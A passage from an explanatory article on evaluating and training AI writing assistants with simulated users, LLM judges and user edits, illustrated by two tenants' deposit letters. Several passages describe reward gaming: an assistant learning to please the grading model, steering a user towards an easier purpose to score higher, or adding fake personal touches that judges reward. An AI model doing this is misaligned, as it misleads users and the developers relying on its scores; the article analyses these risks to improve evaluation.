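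WildBench favours this simpler method because both use the same format, a single reply to a real conversation. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fitted user scored one to two points higher, whichever simulator played the user. Still, most of the checklist gain seems to come from practising on real people's messages, not from grading whole conversations. The study with people didn't include the simpler method.

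### Letting the simulated user give the grade

A judge has to infer whether the user would be satisfied. The simulated user could instead rate its own satisfaction, and training could use that rating as the reward. *RLVER* (2025) did this for empathetic conversation, with rewards based on the simulated user's emotions. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to general assistants.

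The simulators were trained on WildChat to write a hidden evaluation before each message, with a short thought, a verdict on whether the assistant followed the instructions, the user's reaction, a summary of any feedback, and a rating from 1 to 5. The people in WildChat had not given such ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the assistant's response and the person's next message. In 85% of cases, the person had continued without praise or complaint, which left little evidence of how satisfied they were. The simulated users' ratings are therefore imitations of Gemini's guesses.

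The assistant in this experiment was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The reward for a conversation was the average of the ratings for its replies:

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the rating of reply $t$ and $T$ is the number of replies, at most three. If the simulated newsletter writer rates a clarifying question 3 and the next two drafts 5, the reward is 4.3. If the assistant writes an essay immediately and the simulated writer rates it and two revisions 4 each, the reward is 4.0. In both cases, the final draft's rating has a weight of only one third.

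Naous and colleagues compared these ratings with an external judge's scores for each reply. In the table, the "trained" user is the simulator that learned to write evaluations, and the "prompted" user is a model of the same size with role-playing instructions.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Small judge, 3 billion parameters | 32.5% |
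| Trained | Small judge, 3 billion parameters | 34.8% |
| Prompted | Larger judge, 14 billion parameters | 39.8% |
| Prompted | User's own rating | 40.5% |
| Trained | Larger judge, 14 billion parameters | 41.1% |
| Trained | User's own rating | 41.4% |

With the trained user, the results were 41.44% using its own ratings and 41.08% using the larger judge's. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated tests of the same assistant, so it is a tie, but training without the larger judge took less than half the computation.

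Unlike Suh and colleagues, this team varied both the judge and the simulated user. Replacing the small judge with the larger one added six to seven points, while replacing the prompted user with the trained one added only one to two. The choice of judge mattered more here, although the small judge, with 3 billion parameters, is very weak. Both kinds of simulated user started from a real person's first message, which removes one of the differences that seemed to matter in the earlier study.

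The outcome in every row is a WildBench checklist score graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no people tested the assistants. Gemini also supplied the ratings used to train the simulators, so an assistant trained on those ratings may have learned to produce responses that Gemini rates highly.

Naous and colleagues checked the simulators' ratings against those of real people, using conversations from *SimulatorArena*. On document writing, the correlation was 0.27 for the simulator used in training and 0.34 for the largest simulator. A prompted model of the same size as the training simulator reached only 0.07, so learning from logged conversations helped. But Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which served as the larger judge, reached 0.33 when prompted to rate replies as a user. The human ratings come from different people, who may use the scale differently, and this would lower the correlations even for a good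 grader. Even so, the correlations are too weak for a simulated user's satisfaction to be treated as a measure of a real writer's.

### Gains with people despite a role-playing user

Wu and colleagues also trained with a role-playing simulator, yet people rated their assistant higher than the untrained one. One likely reason is that their assistant practised the same task that people later tested it on, writing documents. The assistant in the study by Suh and colleagues practised on general requests but was tested only on writing.

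Wu and colleagues also used a different reward. They rewarded their assistant directly for asking questions, a habit it can learn even from an unrealistic user. When they trained a version on coding and tested it on unrelated reading questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The habit therefore carried over to new tasks but wasn't always useful.

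In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training with imperfect simulated users also carried over to people. Participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, though the simulation of impatient users had not been designed to capture this pattern. Human evaluation is still necessary, according to the paper, because simulated users systematically distort behaviour.

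The apparent gain also depends on the baseline. *COLLABLLM* reports a large gap in top ratings for documents relative to the untrained Llama model. Microsoft Research's account of the project reports a much smaller lead in average document quality over the best baseline, and chance could easily explain that lead. The two studies' results may therefore differ less than they seem to.

Finally, the two studies asked people for different kinds of judgment. Wu and colleagues had each person work with one assistant and then rate the finished document and the interaction. These ratings could therefore reflect how an early question improved the document later, but a pleasant conversation may also have made people rate the document more generously.

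Suh and colleagues asked people to choose between two assistants' replies as they arrived. A question about who reads the newsletter may look worse than a complete draft, even if answering it would lead to a better post. If the writer chose the question, her answer would help both assistants, because they continued from the same conversation. The study could therefore miss much of the benefit that *COLLABLLM* was designed to provide. A fairer test would give each person a separate conversation with each assistant and then ask which finished document they would use.

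## What a finished text leaves out about the writer's purpose

Which document a person would use depends on what they need it for, and the text alone may not show that. Suppose two tenants, Ruth and Daniel, each ask an assistant for a letter to a landlord who hasn't returned a deposit. Ruth rented from a family friend and wants to stay on good terms with him. Daniel has given up on his landlord and is preparing a court claim.

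The assistant writes the same polished page for both. The page gives the address and the amount, requests payment within 14 days, and expresses hope for a friendly solution while "reserving all rights". A judge with a rubric for clarity, completeness and tone might give it 8 out of 10 both times. But Ruth can't send it, because the last line reads as a threat, and Daniel can't rely on it, because it lacks the dates and evidence he wants a court to see.

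*Fit to purpose* is how well an artifact serves what this user wanted it for. To grade it, a judge would need to know things like these:

| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The landlord, an old friend of her parents | The landlord, and later a court |
| Intended use | Getting the money without an argument | Proving that he asked and set a deadline |
| Facts only the writer knows | She agreed by phone to pay for a broken blind | He has dated photographs of every room |
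| Voice | First names, short sentences | Formal and impersonal |
| Ruled out in conversation | Any mention of the law | An apology for the state of the kitchen |

A judge that reads the whole conversation has access to what the tenants ruled out, but not to the phone call if Ruth never mentioned it.

### What a question is worth

A grade that ignores purpose also affects whether the assistant learns to ask about it. Suppose a friendly note is worth 9 points to Ruth and 2 to Daniel, a formal demand is worth 2 to Ruth and 9 to Daniel, and the polished page is worth 6 to each. An assistant that doesn't know which tenant it is helping does best with the polished page and averages 6. If it asks first, it can write the right letter each time and earn 9. The value of asking is the difference:

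$$V = \mathbb{E}_g\left[\max_y R(y,g)\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}_g\left[R(y,g)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the letter, $g$ is the user's purpose, $R(y,g)$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over the purposes a user might have. In this example $V$ is 3 points.

Now suppose the judge sees only the letter and gives the polished page an 8 and the other two a 7 each. The polished page then scores highest for every user, so $V$ is zero and the assistant gains nothing by finding out what the user wants. A developer can reward questions separately, as the interactivity score in *COLLABLLM* does, but the assistant then earns that reward whether or not it uses the answers. A hidden target makes the reward depend on the user's purpose, but it uses one text to represent everything the user would have accepted.

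### What writers do with suggestions

Grading a text by itself also ignores the work of fitting it into a document. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about assistants that suggest the next piece of text while a person writes. The writer can accept, edit or reject each suggestion, and the paper argues that acceptance depends less on how well a suggestion is written than on whether it matches what the writer means to say. It criticises earlier evaluations, including those by Ying and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues, for overlooking this.

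Thirty people from universities and technology companies tried four versions of a writing assistant, all based on GPT-5.1:

| When the assistant offers text | Editing time | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Only on request | 46.4 min | – |
| Unprompted, based on the current text | 32.9 min | 18.6% |
| Unprompted, also using the writer's earlier decisions | 31.1 min | 21.6% |
| Unprompted, with timing and method adapted to the stage of writing | 31.3 min | 27.9% |

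Writers accepted fewer than three in ten suggestions, yet they spent 14 to 15 minutes less on editing than when they had to ask for help. A short suggestion that misses the point probably does little harm because the writer can ignore it, but a writer who receives a complete letter of the wrong kind has to repair it or start again.

The adaptive version waits longer before interrupting in the early stages, so it offers less text when writers are less likely to accept it. That alone could raise its acceptance rate, even if its suggestions were no better. Editing time stayed about the same. Participants rated workload, usefulness, customisation and adaptability, but not whether the finished texts served their purpose.

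To compare more models, Fang and colleagues replaced the writers with a simulation. They took 60 articles by human authors in 16 kinds of writing and cut them off at 1,688 points. A model continued the text from each point, and a judge compared the continuation with what the author had written next. The judge first looked for faults such as repetition, then compared format and level of detail, and finally checked topic, key facts and intent. Because the judge grades against the original text, which the model can't see, a continuation can fail even if the author might have liked it better.

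The checklist accepted 17.6% of GPT-5.1's suggestions without the history of earlier decisions and 19.6% with it, close to the rates for real writers. But similar rates don't show that the checklist accepts the same suggestions a writer would. Experts marked about 1,200 suggestions as acceptable or not, and the checklist matched them 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the judge model. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15 to 0.25. When GPT-5.1 gave a single overall verdict instead, it matched the experts 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. If both figures cover the same verdicts, chance alone would give about 77%. The experts also worked from their own checklist and could see the original continuation, whereas a writer decides what to do with their own unfinished text.

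The checklist can still catch errors that a general impression of similarity would miss. In one of the paper's examples, the author writes that "some studies suggest" a benefit, and the model states the benefit as a fact. In Daniel's letter, "the blind was already broken" would read just as well as "I believe the blind was already broken", but the change could embarrass him in court.

### Drafts that need less repair

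An earlier study compared users' opinions of a text with those of outside readers. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, had 39 crowd workers correct news summaries written by four language models. Other people, who had not edited anything, then rated a sample of the original summaries. The results for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 were:

| Measure | TextDavinci | TextBabbage |
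|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, rated by users out of 5 | 4.20 | 3.40 |
| Average size of users' edits, in words | 12.4 | 16.3 |
| Consistent with the article, according to outside readers | 65% | 89% |

Users found TextDavinci the most helpful of the four models and changed its summaries the least. Outside readers found TextBabbage's summaries the most consistent and relevant, although they rated TextDavinci higher for coherence. TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles, which keeps a summary accurate but may leave the user with more to rewrite. Using the consistency ratings as a training reward would have favoured the kind of draft that users changed most.

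In the same study, people wrote metaphors with a model's help. Those who used TextDavinci were the most satisfied with their sentences, while outside readers preferred sentences written with another model, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

The summary result is stronger, but it concerns how useful a draft is as a starting point, not how well it fits the user's own purpose. Lee and colleagues told the users to make each summary consistent, relevant and coherent, and the users didn't need the summaries for anything else.

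### A purpose that changes during the work

So far, Ruth and Daniel have known what they wanted from the start. But the design researchers Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross argued in 2001 that in creative design, the problem and the solution often develop together. A designer tries an idea, learns something about the problem from it, and changes the goal.

The same can happen with a letter. Suppose Ruth's first draft lists her requests in order, and she notices that the landlord has ignored four messages in three months. She decides she wants a formal demand after all. The draft was useful because it changed her mind, even though she won't send it.

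A hidden target can't account for a change in the writer's purpose during the conversation. If the target is a friendly letter, the simulated Ruth keeps wanting a friendly letter however the conversation goes. An assistant that helped her see the pattern and then wrote a good formal demand would get a low grade. Using several friendly letters as references wouldn't help, because they would all serve a purpose she no longer has.

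A developer could instead grade the artifact against the purpose the user has at the end of the conversation. That would give credit for the formal demand, but it would let the assistant earn a higher grade by steering people towards purposes that are easy to satisfy. If it talks Daniel out of going to court, a short and pleasant note may get full marks. Talking him out of it could be good advice or a way of avoiding difficult work, and a grader can't tell which from his final purpose alone.

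Fang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how intent develops. In their simulation, acceptance rose over the course of an article for every model, which they attribute to the writer's intent becoming clearer. But the writers had finished these articles before the experiment, so their intentions couldn't change during it. The rise shows that later passages are easier to predict from what comes before, which would also be true if a writer had planned the whole article before writing it.

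### Telling the judge what the text is for

The most direct fix is to include the purpose in the judge's instructions, as Suh and colleagues did with their summaries of users' goals. Judges can apply a stated purpose quite well. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests assistants that remember users' preferences. Its judge, based on GPT-4.1, first checks a response against the user's true intent and then rates its errors from 0 to 5. The judge's ratings agreed with those of human experts at a weighted kappa of 0.87, a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.52 to 0.78 between people and judges that knew a simulated user's preferences, although those judges graded how the assistant interacted with the user instead of a finished artifact.

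In both cases the benchmark supplied the correct intent or preference. A developer working with real conversations has to infer it, and if the inference is wrong, a judge may consistently apply the wrong purpose. Checks on judges can also be less demanding than a comparison with people. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) had other language models vote on whether the judge had followed its instructions.

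A judge asked whether a text suits the user can also reward text that only seems personal. *APM* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as a judge of personalised responses. A 27-billion-parameter model scored 16% to 30% higher than one with 0.8 billion parameters, although neither had any information about the user. Scores also rose when the researchers told a model to write as if it knew the user well. An assistant trained on these grades could learn to add "as someone who values fairness" to Daniel's letter without knowing anything about him.

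The remedy in *APM* resembles the case of the two tenants. Each simulated user is equally likely to want a stylistic quality or its opposite. If a judge gives a letter 8 out of 10 for warmth, the letter scores 8 for a user who wants warmth and, with the scale reversed, 3 for one who doesn't. An assistant that ignores what the user wants therefore averages 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, whatever the judge's biases. This works for qualities that some people want and others don't, but it is harder to apply to facts, because no user would want a letter that misstates Ruth's agreement about the blind.

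A judge could also learn what a person likes from their past decisions. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had 32 trained annotators choose between pairs of chatbot replies and explain their choices afterwards while watching a replay. The researchers then showed a judge up to eight of one annotator's earlier choices and asked it to predict that annotator's choices on new pairs.

Giving the judge examples raised its accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points. That was the best result from many combinations of judge model, number of examples and type of information, so the usual gain was smaller. The annotators' explanations helped most, while records of how they had moved through the task often made predictions worse. The judge also had more difficulty with people whose choices differed from the consensus, the group an ordinary judge serves worst.

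The annotators in this study graded stock conversations rather than answers to their own requests, so a judge could learn their tastes but not what they needed a text for. A person's taste may stay much the same from one letter to the next. If Ruth has always preferred friendly letters, a judge trained on her past choices will probably mark down a formal demand the one time she needs it.

Users could state their purpose by writing criteria before the work starts. Ruth might ask for a friendly letter of under 200 words with no legal language, which would rule out the polished page. But He and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people struggle to turn unspoken standards into instructions for a model, and that evaluators' criteria can change as they check outputs. Ruth may not know that she objects to "reserving all rights" until she reads it. Letting her revise the criteria after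 each draft would help, though they would then depend partly on what the assistant had shown her.

### Learning from the user's corrections

Someone who needs a letter will often correct the draft before sending it, and the corrections contain information that she might never have put into a rubric. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, treat these edits as a cost:

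$$c_t = \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the assistant's text in round $t$ and $y'_t$ is the user's corrected version. The distance $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. It is zero when the user changes nothing, and the assistant's goal is to keep the total distance low over many tasks.

The CIPHER method adapts an assistant to a user's preferences without retraining it. When a user makes substantial edits, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain them, such as "bullet points". For a new task, the program finds the descriptions from the most similar earlier tasks and adds them to the assistant's instructions. This lets preferences depend on what a text is for. The simulated user in the experiment wanted emails to friends to be informal, with no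 closing line, and emails to superiors to be structured and respectful.

Across 200 tasks with GPT-4 playing the user, CIPHER reduced total edits by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Two simpler methods inferred one general preference from past edits and applied it to every text. They reduced edits to emails but increased edits to summaries by 20% and 35%. An assistant that applies a person's past preferences to a text with a different use can therefore do worse than one that learned nothing.

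The human evidence is limited. Three people edited a small set of summaries and made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's summaries as to those from an assistant that knew the correct preference. Gao and colleagues had told them which preference to follow, so even these edits didn't reflect the editors' own purposes.

Counting tokens also ignores how important each correction is. Ruth may delete "I reserve all my rights", which makes the letter safe to send, and then rewrite a harmless opening paragraph of 40 words, which adds far more to the count. Fang and colleagues propose a distance that gives more weight to correcting facts and reasoning than to changing the surface of a text. In records of people revising a language model's suggestions, this distance had a correlation of 0.69 with editing time, compared with 0.59 for a plain count of changed characters. The plain count is therefore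 a reasonable guide to effort, but neither measure shows whether the edited text served its purpose.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to train an assistant on users' edits: imitating the corrected text, learning to prefer it to the original, and learning to predict and reduce how much the user edits. Imitation works badly if the user fixed only the worst problems, because the assistant also copies the faults that remain. Learning a preference requires only that the correction improved the text. The researchers trained an assistant in each way, then chose among the resulting versions according to how much users edited their texts. This combination did better than any single method on tasks adapted from those of Gao and colleagues, again with simulated users.

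Fang and colleagues also used writers' decisions as a training reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO, using the suggestions that people in their study had accepted, or the final edited text, as references. The share of its suggestions that passed the checklist rose from about 1% to 10% when the model also had the history of earlier decisions. The reward used the same checklist, so the result shows that a model can learn from this signal but not that writers found its suggestions more useful.

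A text that the user doesn't change is the hardest case to interpret, because it may be right or the user may have missed what was wrong with it. Daniel isn't a lawyer, so he might send the polished page without noticing that it needs dates, and the page would get a perfect score. If he abandons the draft and writes his own, there may be no edit to record. Scoring by edits can also penalise an assistant for helping. The friendly draft that made Ruth change her mind would score very badly, because she replaced almost all of it.

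### Asking the user

The user's own rating seems the natural grade, although users can be wrong about how much an assistant has helped them. Only the user knows everything in the table about the two letters. Using the user's rating also avoids relying on experts, who in *WebDevJudge* often disagreed with the people who had requested the web pages.

Lee and colleagues tested this with crossword puzzles, where they could check the answers. They recruited 350 people to solve five puzzles with the help of one of the four models. Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful on every puzzle, but it led to significantly more accurate solutions on only one, and its users did significantly worse on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook fluent, confident errors for help.

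The writer of a letter can make the same mistake, even though a letter has no answer key. Ruth can tell immediately whether a draft sounds like her. Daniel can judge whether his letter sounds formal, but he may not find out whether it contains the right evidence until a court reads it, after the end-of-conversation rating has been given.

A developer could ask users a month later whether they sent the letter, what they changed before sending it and whether it got them what they wanted. One landlord's reply would be weak evidence of a letter's quality, since a stubborn landlord may ignore a good letter. If users were assigned to different assistants at random, differences between landlords would tend to average out over many letters. The answers would arrive too slowly to grade every training conversation, but the developer could use them to check whether the assistant with the higher judge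 scores also wrote letters that worked more often.
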